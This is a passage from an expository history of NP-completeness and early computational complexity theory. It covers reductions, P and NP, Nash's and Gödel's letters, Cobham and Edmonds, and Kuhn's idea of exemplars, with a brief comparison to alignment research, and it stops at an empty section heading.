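# NP-completeness and the founding of computational complexity theory

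## Problems, algorithms, reductions and scientific exemplars

Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem. Its best-known concept is NP-completeness, a property of thousands of problems in logic, scheduling, network design and other fields. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any of these problems. Nobody has found a method that quickly solves even one of them in every case, and such a method would yield quick methods for all the others. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

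The number of known NP-complete problems grew fast. In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Stephen Cook in effect proved three problems NP-complete. Leonid Levin, then a student in Moscow, reached much the same results independently and published them in 1973. Richard Karp's 1972 paper listed 21 problems, 19 of them new by Johnson's count in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* (2012). The catalogue at the back of Garey and Johnson's *Computers and Intractability* (1979) has more than 300 main entries and several times as many results in total, according to the preface. Johnson recalls that it covered most of what researchers had published by mid-1978.

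The number of problems known to be NP-complete grew from three to about 300 in eight years, through the work of many people. In an introduction to *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, Karp (2010) recalls that he enjoyed working on the early proofs and found most of them easy. They were easy partly because of what such a proof has to establish.

### Finding a solution and checking one

Suppose a dinner host has a list of guests, a list of pairs who refuse to share a table, and a certain number of tables, each large enough for everybody. Can the host seat all the guests so that no hostile pair shares a table? In complexity theory, a *problem* is a general question like this one, with the details left open. Specifying the guests, the hostile pairs and the number of tables gives one *input* to the problem, which Garey and Johnson call an instance. Seating is a *decision problem* because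 the answer is always yes or no. Mathematicians call it graph colouring, with guests as points, lines joining hostile pairs, and tables as colours. It appears on Karp's list as "chromatic number".

Difficulty is a property of the whole problem, not of any single party. The answer for one party is either yes or no, so a program that just prints the right word would be fast but useless. An algorithm solves the problem only if it gives the right answer for every possible party.

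Suppose the guests are Ana, Ben, Chloe, David and Eva. Each has quarrelled with the next on the list, and Eva has also quarrelled with Ana. With three tables, the answer is yes, because every quarrelling pair can be separated. Ana and Chloe sit at the first table, Ben and David at the second, and Eva at the third. Checking this seating only requires confirming that each of the five quarrelling pairs is apart. The check stays short for a big party, because 100 guests can have at most 4,950 quarrelling pairs.

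The obvious way to find the plan is to try every arrangement, of which there are 3⁵ = 243 for five guests and 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, for a hundred. Cleverer methods skip most of these arrangements, but for three tables every known method still takes a very long time on some large parties.

With two tables, the host doesn't need to search through seating plans. Suppose Ana sits at the first table. Ben and Eva have quarrelled with Ana, so both must sit at the second. Chloe has quarrelled with Ben, and David with Eva, so Chloe and David must both sit at the first. But they have quarrelled with each other. The host had no choice at any step, apart from which table to call the first, so no plan exists. The same procedure works for any guest list. If some guests have no chain of quarrels linking them to Ana, the host starts again with one of them. The host checks each quarrel at most twice. A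 problem that seems to need exhaustive search can therefore have a shortcut, and a small change to the problem can remove it.

### Running time, P and NP

The *input length*, n, is the number of symbols in the written description of the input. Algorithms can be compared by their *worst-case running time*, which gives, for each n, the largest number of steps an algorithm takes on any input of that length. This measure can overstate how slow an algorithm is in practice. Garey and Johnson point to the simplex method for linear programming (finding the best quantities under a set of linear constraints), which takes exponential time on some specially built inputs but performs impressively in practice. They add that exponential-time algorithms that work this well are rare.

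An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Researchers chose this threshold in the 1960s partly because it does not depend on the type of computer. *P* is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Seating at two tables is in P. The number of steps in an exhaustive search, by contrast, usually grows like 2ⁿ or faster. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the two kinds of growth compare as follows.

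| Input length n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 125 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

At n = 10, the n³ and 2ⁿ algorithms take about the same time. At n = 100, the 2ⁿ algorithm would need almost 3,000 times the present age of the universe. Faster hardware does little to change this. Garey and Johnson calculated that in an hour, a computer a thousand times faster could handle inputs ten times as long with the n³ algorithm, but only about ten symbols longer with the 2ⁿ algorithm.

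*NP* is the class of decision problems whose yes answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For the seating problem, the proof is a seating plan. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time" rather than "not polynomial". The name comes from an imaginary machine. Allender's *A Status Report on the P versus NP Question* describes this machine as receiving a "magic word" along with its input and accepting if any such word would lead it to accept. Allender suggests thinking of the magic word as a proof.

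Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker that can solve the problem on its own can ignore the proof. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse also holds, so that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The definition of NP requires proofs only for yes answers. If there is no acceptable way to seat a hundred guests at three tables, nobody knows a general way to prove it in a few pages.

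### Reductions and the direction of hardness

A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns every input of A into an input of B with the same yes-or-no answer.

Let A be the problem of seating guests at three tables and B the problem of seating them at four. The translation takes any guest list and adds one newcomer, Fred, who quarrels with every other guest. If the original guests fit at three tables, the enlarged party fits at four, because Fred can sit alone at the fourth. If the enlarged party fits at four tables, Fred must be alone at one of them, so the original guests fit at the other three. The two answers are therefore always the same, and adding Fred only requires writing down one more name and one more quarrel for each guest.

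Suppose someone discovers a fast algorithm for four tables. A host with three tables can then add Fred to the list, run the new algorithm and read off the answer. The total time stays polynomial. A translation that takes at most n² steps can write at most n² symbols, so an algorithm for B that takes n³ steps on an input of length n will take at most (n²)³ = n⁶ steps on the translated input, for a total of at most n² + n⁶. The translation must run in polynomial time. Otherwise, it could solve A by exhaustive search and then write down a trivial party with the right answer, and we would learn nothing about B from the "reduction".

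A reduction from A to B thus supports two statements, which are logically the same:

- If B has a polynomial-time algorithm, then A has one.
- If A has no polynomial-time algorithm, then B has none.

If problem A can be efficiently translated into problem B, an efficient algorithm for B also gives one for A, so if A is hard, B is hard too. To show that a new problem is hard, researchers therefore translate a problem already believed to be hard *into* the new one.

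Beginners often get the direction backwards. In the seating problem, Fred also gives a reduction from two tables to three. A student who believed that three tables were hard and made this mistake would conclude that two tables must be hard too, although the procedure that started with Ana solves that case easily. The reduction shows only that three tables are at least as hard as two. The mistake is easier to make because "reducing" something normally makes it smaller, whereas here A "reduces to" a problem at least as hard as A. Allender remarks that many people find the name confusing and traces it to reducing fractions, which rewrites an expression in a more fundamental form.

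One problem Cook considered in 1971 was deciding whether one network contains a copy of another. He thought it "fruitless" to look for a polynomial-time method, because such a method would also yield polynomial-time methods for many other problems that appeared intractable.

### NP-hard and NP-complete problems

A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. It is not obvious that NP-complete problems exist, because infinitely many problems, including ones nobody has thought of yet, would all have to reduce to a single one. Cook's theorem gave the first example, *SAT*, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Cook also treated the restricted version now called *3SAT*, in which the formula is a list of clauses of three terms each, such as "x or y or not z".

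After that, proving problems NP-complete became much easier because reductions can be chained. If every problem in NP reduces to SAT, and SAT reduces to some new problem, then every problem in NP reduces to the new problem. To prove a problem NP-complete, researchers therefore need only show that its yes answers are easy to check and reduce one known NP-complete problem to it. They can then reduce from the new problem in later proofs.

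The seating problem shows how short an NP-completeness proof can be. 3SAT reduces to seating at three tables, so the three-table problem is NP-complete. The lecture slides *Intractability II* (Wayne, 2005) list this reduction in terms of graph colouring. Fred reduces the three-table problem to the four-table problem, and a plan for four tables is easy to check, so the four-table problem is NP-complete too. Most published reductions take more ingenuity, but the proofs still combine a reduction from a known NP-complete problem with a demonstration that solutions are easy to check.

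None of this proves that any NP-complete problem is hard. If P equals NP, all of them have polynomial-time algorithms. Their hardness is a *conditional result*, meaning that it depends on an unproved hypothesis, here P ≠ NP. Karp wrote in the opening lines of the 1972 paper, reprinted on the blog Computational Complexity (2005), that the theorems "strongly suggest, but do not imply" that the problems will stay intractable forever. Still, each new NP-complete problem slightly strengthens the case that they are hard, since a fast algorithm for it would succeed where everyone working on the others has failed. Karp later put the number of NP-complete problems in the thousands, in *P Versus NP*.

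### Kuhn's exemplars

The definition of a reduction fits in two sentences but doesn't show how to find one. People learn to find reductions from examples. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) made this kind of learning central to his account of how sciences develop.

Kuhn used the word *paradigm* for a scientific achievement that supplies a community, for a time, with model problems and solutions. It must be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Before a field has a paradigm, schools compete over fundamentals. Kuhn called this the pre-paradigm period, and later writers call it the *preparadigmatic* stage. His main example is the study of light before Newton, when every writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations and was fairly free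 to choose which observations to explain. Research on electricity was similar until Benjamin Franklin's theory convincingly explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Most researchers then stopped arguing about first principles and turned to narrower, more exact work.

Readers complained that Kuhn used the word "paradigm" in too many ways, and one of them counted at least 22. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn therefore distinguished the whole set of a community's shared commitments, which includes its laws, models and values, from one element of that set, the *exemplar*. An exemplar is a concrete solved problem that shows students and working scientists how to do their job. Students meet exemplars in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters, and working scientists meet them in journals.

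Kuhn's evidence was the familiar experience of students who read a chapter, believe they understand it perfectly, and then cannot do the exercises. They succeed when they see that a new problem resembles one they have already solved. Newton's second law, f = ma, takes one form for a falling stone, another for a pendulum and a third for a pair of linked springs, and students cannot work out from the formula alone which form to write down. Researchers learn in the same way. Galileo saw a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then analysed a solid pendulum by imagining it as many of Galileo's small pendulums joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli treated water flowing out of a tank like Huygens's pendulum.

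A reduction also treats one problem as another in disguise, so the idea of an exemplar suits NP-completeness well. But Kuhn held that when a scientist sees two situations as alike, the question "Similar with respect to what?" usually can't be fully answered with a rule. For a reduction it can, because the two inputs must have the same yes or no answer, and the author must prove that they do. Finding a reduction takes the trained eye that Kuhn described, but a reader without it can still check the proof.

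Calling complexity theory before 1971 "preparadigmatic" stretches Kuhn's term, because Kuhn set mathematics apart as a field whose first firm paradigms date from prehistory. In the postscript, Kuhn also withdrew the suggestion that immature fields have no paradigms. Even rival schools have their own, and a maturing field gains a particular kind, one that "identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution" and assures capable people that they will succeed. That is a more useful test for a mathematical subject than whether it has rival schools. The field can be small, since Kuhn had in mind communities of perhaps a hundred people, sometimes fewer. Computer scientists have used the word "paradigm" more loosely. In the retrospective *NP-completeness*, Papadimitriou called the concept the field's "favorite paradigm", and also its fad, punching bag and alibi, at a time when about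 6,000 papers a year mentioned it in their titles, abstracts or keywords.

Alignment theory is mathematical work on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and agent foundations is the part of it that seeks precise definitions of agency, goals, reasoning and self-modification. Researchers in these areas often say they have no shared method comparable to the reduction, and some call their field preparadigmatic. Complexity theory in the 1970s is a natural comparison because it is a well-documented case of a young mathematical field acquiring such a method within a few years.

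## Theories of computational difficulty before 1971

In private letters in the mid-1950s, the mathematicians John Nash and Kurt Gödel each asked how far anyone can improve on exhaustive search. Computer scientists did not see these letters for decades, and the published theory started separately, around 1960. Within ten years its founders had proved that extremely hard problems exist, but almost none were problems that anyone had wanted to solve.

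### Nash on ciphers, 1955

Nash, now best known for game theory, wrote to the US National Security Agency (NSA) in January 1955 about a cipher machine he had invented. The letters, transcribed as *John Nash on cryptography* (1955), concern ciphers with a secret key of r binary digits. Nash assumed that the enemy knows everything except the key. After the enemy has intercepted about r digits of scrambled message, roughly one key fits them, so the enemy can in principle break the cipher, and only the labour of finding the key protects it.

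Trying every r-bit key takes up to 2ʳ attempts. Simple ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another, are much easier to break because a code-breaker can recover the key piece by piece. Nash estimated the work for these at something like r² or r³. He proposed classifying ciphers by how fast the work grows with r, and conjectured that it grows exponentially for "almost all sufficiently complex types of enciphering". He could not prove this and did not expect anyone else to.

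Johnson points out that the conjecture would imply P ≠ NP. His argument uses the problem of deciding, given some messages in both plain and encrypted form, whether any key that fits them starts with a given string of digits. This problem is in NP because a complete key is a proof that is easy to check. If P equalled NP, a code-breaker could answer such questions quickly and find the whole key one digit at a time, with about r questions, so breaking the cipher could not be exponentially difficult.

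Nash did not generalize from r² and r³ to polynomial time. He also had no way to tell whether a particular cipher was hard to break, and his own machine's cipher was not. The NSA turned the machine down in March 1955 and concluded in an internal note that it "affords only limited security". Decades later, in *The Cryptography of John Nash*, Rivest and Shamir reported attacks that they and their students had found. A machine with n = 256 storage places has a key of almost 4,000 bits, yet an attacker who can choose which messages it encrypts can break it in on the order of n² steps.

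The agency declassified the letters in 2011 and announced their display in *National Cryptologic Museum Opens New Exhibit on Dr. John Nash* (2012).

### Gödel on proofs, 1956

Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. On 20 March 1956 he wrote to John von Neumann, a mathematician and computer pioneer who was ill with cancer. In the letter, translated as *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956), he considered a machine that decides whether a logical formula F has a proof of n symbols. A machine can always do this by trying every string of n symbols. Let φ(n) be the largest number of steps the machine takes for a given n, over all formulas F. Gödel asked how fast φ(n) must grow for the best possible machine.

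Gödel knew that the number of steps a machine needs to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n must grow at least in proportion to n. If it grew no faster than n or n², he wrote, the consequences would be "of the greatest significance". Mathematicians could choose n so large that a longer proof would be of no use to them, and leave their yes-or-no questions to the machine. Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether a formula has a proof of any length, but that result does not apply here, because limiting the proof's length makes the search finite.

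Gödel thought such a fast machine was entirely possible. It would reduce the work from N trials to about log N or (log N)² steps, and number theorists already knew of reductions that large in some calculations. He also asked how quickly a machine can test whether a number is prime. That question stayed open until 2002, when Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time algorithm.

Johnson credits Gödel with using worst-case running time when few others did, and with having some idea of the whole class of problems that exhaustive search can solve. Like Nash, Gödel thought in terms of small powers and did not generalise to polynomial time. Nothing in the letter suggests that his problem was special. Fortnow and Homer (2002) note in *A Short History of Computational Complexity* that it is now known to be NP-complete. The fast machine Gödel hoped for would therefore also solve the seating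 problem and break Nash's ciphers, so the two men's guesses cannot both be right. Hartmanis and Chari (1994), in *On the Intellectual Terrain around NP*, find it strange that Gödel, who had discovered the limits of formal proof, was the optimist.

In a letter of 1949, von Neumann had already asked about the complexity of a procedure for deciding statements of elementary algebra and geometry, according to *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* (Urquhart, 2010). But he died in 1957, and nobody has found a reply to Gödel's letter. Gödel seems to have dropped the subject. His letter became widely known only in 1989, when Juris Hartmanis published a translation. By then Hartmanis and others had built complexity theory without drawing on either letter.

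### Counting steps

The theory grew out of Turing's work showing that some problems have no algorithm. He used the *Turing machine*, a simple mathematical model of a computer in which a control unit with a finite number of states reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. Cook (1983), in *An Overview of Computational Complexity*, names Michael Rabin as one of the first to ask, in 1960, what it means for one computable function to be harder to compute than another. Rabin proved that, under any reasonable measure of the resources a computation uses, raising the limit on those resources far enough allows more yes-or-no functions to be computed within it.

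Hartmanis and Stearns named the field in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965), which measured time as the number of steps, T(n), taken by a Turing machine with several tapes. Two of their results made this measure workable. First, constant factors don't matter. A machine that packs two symbols into each square and stores a little more in its control unit can do two old steps in one new one, so anything computable in T(n) steps is also computable in about T(n)/2. Second, a machine with one tape can simulate a machine with any number of tapes in at most about T(n)² steps.

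### The time hierarchy theorem

Let T and U be time limits that a machine can keep count of as it runs, such as n² and n⁵, and suppose U(n) eventually outgrows every constant multiple of T(n)². The *time hierarchy theorem* states that some decision problem can be solved within U(n) steps but not within T(n) steps.

The proof uses *diagonalization*, which Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. The proof starts with a table that has a row for every program and a column for every input, where input 1 is the text of program 1, input 2 is the text of program 2, and so on.

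| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | yes | no | no |
| Program 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Program 3 | no | yes | no |
| New problem | no | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses the answers on the diagonal, where each program is given its own text as input. It therefore differs from every row above it in at least one place, so no program in the table solves the new problem. The theorem requires that no program solve the new problem in T(n) steps, but that some program solve it in U(n). The argument follows, restated for decision problems.

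1. Build a program D. Given the text of any program, D runs that program on its own text and keeps count of the time.
2. If the program answers before D has used up U(n) steps, where n is the length of the text, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise D stops and answers no. The problem that D solves is therefore solvable within U(n) steps.
3. Suppose some program P solves the same problem within T(n) steps. D needs longer than P to go through P's steps, partly because P may have more tapes than D. The one-tape result keeps the cost below c × T(n)², where the constant c depends on P.
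4. Since U(n) outgrows c × T(n)², D has time to finish whenever the text is long enough. If P's text is too short, add blank lines at the end that D skips. The longer text describes a program that behaves exactly like P.
5. On that text, D gives the opposite answer to P. So P does not solve the problem after all.

With T = n² and U = n⁵, the theorem yields a problem that takes more than n² steps but no more than n⁵. Fred Hennie and Stearns soon found a faster way to imitate many tapes, so that U only has to outgrow T(n) × log T(n), and U = n³ is enough when T = n². The theorem also implies that some decision problems are solvable in about 2ⁿ steps but have no polynomial-time algorithm. This would hold even if P equalled NP, whereas the hardness of NP-complete problems depends on P and NP being different.

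### Blum's axioms and two strange theorems

Manuel Blum showed in 1967 how much of this theory survives when the cost is something other than time on a Turing machine. A *Blum measure* assigns a cost to running a program on an input, subject to two axioms:

- The cost is defined exactly when the program eventually stops.
- An algorithm can decide, for any program, input and number m, whether the cost is exactly m.

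Running time satisfies both axioms, because anyone can run the program for m steps and see whether it has stopped. Memory does too, if its value is left undefined for programs that loop forever. Assigning zero to every run that stops would satisfy the first axiom but not the second, since checking for a value of zero would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program stops, which Turing had proved impossible.

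Blum proved in his *speed-up theorem* that some problems have no best algorithm, even approximately. For one such problem, given any program that solves it in t(n) steps, there is another that needs only about log t(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs. That program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end. Blum's construction works for any computable speed-up chosen in advance, not just the logarithm.

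Boris Trakhtenbrot in the Soviet Union and Allan Borodin in North America independently proved the *gap theorem*. For any computable increase in a time limit, there are unusual limits t(n) at which that increase makes no more problems solvable. For example, some limits can be raised from t(n) to 2 to the power t(n) without this making any more problems solvable. In *A New Gap Theorem*, Blakey describes even such vast increases as yielding "no additional computational power".

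The proof is short. For each n, running the first n programs on all inputs of length n gives a finite number of runs. Choose more successive time intervals than there are runs, each stretching from some number m to 2ᵐ. Each run stops in at most one interval, so there is at least one in which no run stops. Let t(n) be the start of such an interval. On every input of length n, each of the first n programs then either stops by t(n) or is still running at 2ᵗ⁽ⁿ⁾. A program that always stops within 2ᵗ⁽ⁿ⁾ therefore also stops within t(n), except perhaps on a few short inputs, whose answers can be stored in a list.

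This does not contradict the hierarchy theorem, because for such a t(n) a machine cannot count out t(n) steps within the time allowed. These limits arise only when someone deliberately constructs them. For ordinary limits like n² and 2ⁿ, more time does allow machines to solve more problems.

### Hard problems that nobody had asked about

The hierarchy theorem has a similar weakness. Its hard problem amounts to asking whether a program answers no when it is run on its own text for a limited time, a question with no practical use in engineering. Cook recalled that all the functions the early hierarchy results proved hard seemed "contrived". Hartmanis and Stearns could prove much less about more familiar problems. They showed that a machine can print the first n binary digits of √2 in about n² steps, but they could not determine whether about n steps would be enough. Cook listed that question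 as still open in 1983.

According to Cook, the first substantial lower bound for a "natural" problem on general models of computation came in 1972. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer studied regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, with an added shorthand for repeating a pattern twice. They proved that deciding whether two such expressions describe the same set takes an exponential amount of memory. The hierarchy theorem, which is proved by diagonalization, guarantees that some problems require that much memory. Meyer and Stockmeyer used a reduction to translate computations that use that much memory into questions about regular expressions, which showed that these questions are hard too.

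Diagonalization has not worked for P versus NP. In 1983, Cook wrote that nobody had proved that any natural problem in NP, including all 300 in Garey and Johnson's catalogue, needs more than linear time on a general-purpose model. Hartmanis and Chari explain that diagonalization tends to produce problems too far above the class it starts from. To separate P from NP, it would have to produce a problem outside P but still inside NP, and nobody knew how to do that.

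Complexity theory in the 1960s had an exemplar in the diagonal argument, a solved problem that Rabin, Hartmanis, Stearns and Blum all learned from and adapted. But reusing it mostly led to more theorems about time limits and measures, which gave people outside the field little reason to take it up.

### What theorists worked on in 1969

The main subject of theoretical computer science was automata theory, the study of machines much weaker than Turing's, and most theorists did not work on complexity. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory, and a pushdown automaton adds a stack, from which it can read only the most recently stored item. These machines correspond to kinds of grammar, including those of programming languages. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts how this theory helped to automate the writing of compilers, the programs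 that translate programming languages into machine instructions, until students could do as homework what had once needed a large team.

Perhaps because of that success, automata theory started to look finished. Papadimitriou remembers a widespread feeling among computer scientists in the 1960s that this "previous great paradigm" was no longer a useful abstraction of computation. He counts their dissatisfaction as one reason NP-completeness later caught on. This is one researcher's recollection from about thirty years later, and the conference programmes of the time don't show researchers leaving the field in a rush.

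The first ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) met in California in May 1969. Fischer, Ginsburg and Harrison's *Proceedings of the First Annual ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing* (1969) contains 31 papers. Judging by their titles, 17 were about grammars, formal languages or automata, including "Quasi-Realtime Languages" and "Intercalation Theorems for Stack Languages". At least four continued the abstract theory of complexity, including Borodin's on gaps and one of Blum's on speeding up algorithms. Cook contributed a three-page paper on pushdown machines.

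A two-page paper by Walter Savitch came closer to what followed. It dealt with how well ordinary machines can imitate nondeterministic ones, the imaginary machines that give NP its name. Savitch's theorem, published in full the next year, is that an ordinary machine can do this with at most about the square of the memory the nondeterministic machine uses. The P versus NP question is whether a similar bound holds for time, with some fixed power in place of the square.

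None of the 31 titles mentions scheduling, routing or packing. Yet Fortnow and Homer write that by the late 1960s, researchers knew of a sizable class of practical problems like these for which nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm. Many suspected that no such algorithm existed, but they had no hard evidence for this and no grounds for thinking that the problems were all difficult for the same reason.

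## Polynomial time as a definition that does not depend on the machine

When researchers in the late 1960s said that scheduling and routing had no known polynomial-time algorithm, they were using a standard only a few years old. The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth was already familiar, and Cook traces it to a 1953 paper by von Neumann. But Johnson credits Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, working separately in the mid-1960s, with first singling out the polynomial-time problems as a class worth studying. Cobham wanted a theory of difficulty that did not depend on any particular computer, while Edmonds needed to explain what was good about his new algorithm.

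### Cobham on intrinsic difficulty

Cobham, a mathematician at IBM, spoke at a congress of logicians in Jerusalem in September 1964. He began his talk, "The Intrinsic Computational Difficulty of Functions", by asking whether multiplying is harder than adding. Adding two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n steps, and long multiplication takes about n². But this compares only two methods, and someone may find a faster way to multiply. Cook, then a graduate student at Harvard, took up the question and tried to prove that multiplication needs about n² steps. To his considerable surprise, Andrei Toom's work showed that the exponent can be as close to 1 as one likes.

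Cobham defined L as the class of functions on whole numbers that a Turing machine can compute in time polynomial in the number of digits in the input. He gave two main reasons for thinking the class natural. It stays the same whichever kind of computer is used to define it, and applying one function in L to the result of another gives a function that is also in L.

Cobham also described L without mentioning machines. Cook set out this description in course notes for a class at Berkeley in January 1967, later published as *A Survey of Classes of Primitive Recursive Functions* (2017). L is the smallest class of functions that contains two kinds of starting function and allows two ways of building new ones:

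- The starting functions add one digit to the end of a number, or raise x to the power ℓ(y), where ℓ(y) is the number of digits in y.
- The first way of building is to substitute one function into another.
- The second is *limited recursion on notation*, which computes f(y) by working through y one digit at a time. A function already in the class sets a ceiling on the result.

Ordinary recursion counts up from 0 to y, which takes about 10ⁿ rounds if y has n decimal digits, while working digit by digit takes only n. The power function allows results to be long enough, since x to the power ℓ(y), where ℓ gives the number of digits, has about ℓ(x) × ℓ(y) digits. The ceiling stops results from growing faster than that. Because this description does not involve tapes or steps, it is some evidence that the class is not just a by-product of Turing's design.

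### Edmonds on good algorithms

Suppose a host wants to seat guests in as many pairs as possible, with each pair made up of guests who like each other. Mathematicians call this maximum matching. Trying every set of pairs takes exponential time. Edmonds's *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* (1965) gave an algorithm that takes at most about n⁴ steps for n guests.

The algorithm improves a pairing one pair at a time. Suppose Ben and Chloe sit together while Ana and David sit alone. If Ana likes Ben and Chloe likes David, the host can split up Ben and Chloe and form two pairs instead of one. Longer chains work the same way if they start and end with unpaired guests and every second link is an existing pair. Claude Berge had proved that a pairing with no such chain is already as large as possible, but his method of looking for chains could take exponential time. Closed loops with an odd number of guests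 cause the difficulty. Edmonds shrank each of these loops to a single point, continued the search in the smaller network, and then expanded the loop again.

In a "digression" on efficiency, the paper calls an algorithm "good" if its difficulty grows only "algebraically" with the size of the input, or in today's terms, if it runs in polynomial time. Mathematicians were used to asking whether a finite procedure exists, but one always exists for problems like this one. Edmonds wrote that, for practical purposes, the difference between algebraic and exponential growth is "often more crucial than the difference between finite and non-finite".

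Edmonds left the definition informal. He assumed that any algorithm can be broken into standard steps of comparable cost, and compared this to Church's thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute anything a mechanical procedure can. He also warned against a rigid criterion, because many of the best algorithms of the time, including the simplex method, were not known to satisfy it.

### The supervisor and the assistant

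Another 1965 paper, Edmonds's *Minimum Partition of a Matroid Into Independent Subsets*, came close to defining NP. Edmonds studied how to divide the columns of a matrix into as few linearly independent sets as possible. A special case is to colour the roads of a network with as few colours as possible so that no closed loop is all one colour.

Edmonds imagined a supervisor who sends an assistant to find the best colouring. The assistant must return with the colouring and information that lets the supervisor easily verify that no colouring uses fewer colours. For example, suppose five towns have a road between every two, and the ten roads must be coloured so that no loop is all one colour. A set of roads without a loop can contain at most four of them, so two colours can cover at most eight. The supervisor can quickly check both this argument and a colouring that uses three colours.

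Edmonds proved that the assistant can always find evidence of this kind. If k colours are not enough, some set of roads is more than k times as large as its largest loop-free subset. He called such a theorem a *good characterization*, and pointed out that it does not necessarily come with a good algorithm, since the assistant might have to work for a very long time to find the evidence.

The evidence can be short even when there are very many conditions. In *Maximum Matching and a Polyhedron With 0,1-Vertices*, Edmonds (1965) gave each possible pair of guests a weight and looked for the pairing with the largest total. He described the possible pairings by a list of linear inequalities. The list includes one for every odd-sized group of three or more guests, so its length grows exponentially with the number of guests. Yet a proof that a pairing is best needs to cite no more inequalities than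 there are possible pairs.

Johnson writes that the good characterization "in a sense introduced" NP. The supervisor is the checker, and the assistant's evidence is the proof. But Edmonds required the supervisor to be able to verify both that k colours are enough and that k − 1 are not, while NP requires only the first kind of proof. Seating at two tables meets the stricter requirement, since the host can show either a seating plan or a ring of quarrels with an odd number of guests. Edmonds noted that nobody had a good characterization for graph colouring in general, which is the seating problem with any number of tables. Graph colouring is still in NP because NP doesn't require the second kind of proof.

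In his 1967 notes, Cook compared L with a second class, L⁺, which the logician James Bennett had defined in a 1962 thesis using logical formulas. Cook observed that L⁺ consists of the functions that nondeterministic machines compute in polynomial time. He thought it likely that L⁺ was larger than L, but added that this "may be difficult to prove". Bruce Kapron, who transcribed the notes, believes this is probably the earliest discussion in print of how P and NP are related.

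### How one machine imitates another

Cobham's claim that L does not depend on the computer rests on simulations. Hartmanis and Stearns had shown that a machine with one tape can simulate a machine with several in about the square of the time. Suppose a machine with three tapes runs for T steps, where T is at least the length of the input. A machine with one tape can simulate it as follows.

1. Treat each square of the single tape as a column with three entries, one for each original tape. Mark the three symbols that the original machine is reading.
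2. To imitate one step, sweep along the part of the tape in use and note the three marked symbols. There are only finitely many combinations, so the control unit can remember them.
3. Sweep back, changing the three symbols and moving the marks as the original machine would.

In T steps, the original machine moves at most T squares in either direction from its start, so the part in use is never much longer than 2T squares. Imitating one step takes two sweeps of that part, or about 4T steps, so imitating all T steps takes about 4T² steps.

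This squaring is sometimes unavoidable. A two-tape machine can test in about 3n steps whether a word of length n reads the same backwards, by copying the word and comparing the two copies from opposite ends. Hennie proved in 1965 that a one-tape machine needs time proportional to n² for the same test.

A *random-access machine*, which models real computers more closely than a Turing machine does, has numbered storage cells and can go straight to any one. Cook proposed counting each storage or retrieval of a number as taking steps in proportion to the number's length. A Turing machine with a few tapes can imitate a random-access machine by keeping a list of the cells in use, each with its number and contents, and searching the list whenever it needs to read a cell. In T steps, the random-access machine writes at most about T digits, so the list stays about that short and each search takes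 about T steps. The whole run takes about T² steps, or T⁴ after conversion to a single tape. An n³ algorithm on the random-access machine thus becomes, at worst, an n¹² algorithm on a single-tape Turing machine, which is still polynomial.

Cook wrote in 1983 that "what is a step" has no single clear answer, but that the competing models can generally simulate one another while at most squaring the time. P is therefore the same for these models, though exact times differ. For example, multiplication, the subject of Cobham's opening question, takes polynomial time on all of them. In 1983 the fastest known method for Turing machines with several tapes took about n × log n × log log n steps. Arnold Schönhage had designed a machine that can rearrange its own storage and multiplies in time proportional to n, the same as for addition. Cook concluded that either multiplication is easier than people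 thought or Schönhage's machines "cheat".

### Why results can be chained

In the seating example, an n² translation followed by an n³ algorithm took about n⁶ steps. Putting another n² translation in front makes this n¹². Running any fixed number of polynomial-time algorithms in a row still takes polynomial time.

Different authors can therefore add to a chain of reductions years apart, without needing to know what machine the earlier authors had in mind or how large their exponents were.

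If the limit for a reduction were n² steps, two reductions in a row could exceed it. When each takes n² steps and writes an output of length n², together they take about n⁴ steps. Every author would have to add up the steps across the whole chain of reductions. Allender uses the same arithmetic to argue that no fixed exponent is a natural limit. Plenty of useful programs take n² steps, so a sensible standard should allow them. If two easy computations in a row also count as easy, the standard must then allow n⁴, then n⁸, and so on through all the polynomials.

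Linear time avoids this problem, because two linear-time computations in a row still take linear time. But what can be done in linear time depends on the machine, as the test for palindromes shows. Allender adds that researchers have tried linear and near-linear reductions and found them much less useful for classifying natural problems. A looser standard such as 2ⁿ steps also fails, because a translation could write 2ⁿ symbols, and a 2ⁿ algorithm would then need 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps to process them.

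However, a long chain of reductions is a poor guide to practical running times. If ten reductions each square the length of the input, an n³ algorithm for the last problem gives an n³⁰⁷² algorithm for the first. But the size of the exponent doesn't matter when the goal is to show that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm.

### Encodings and the cost of a multiplication

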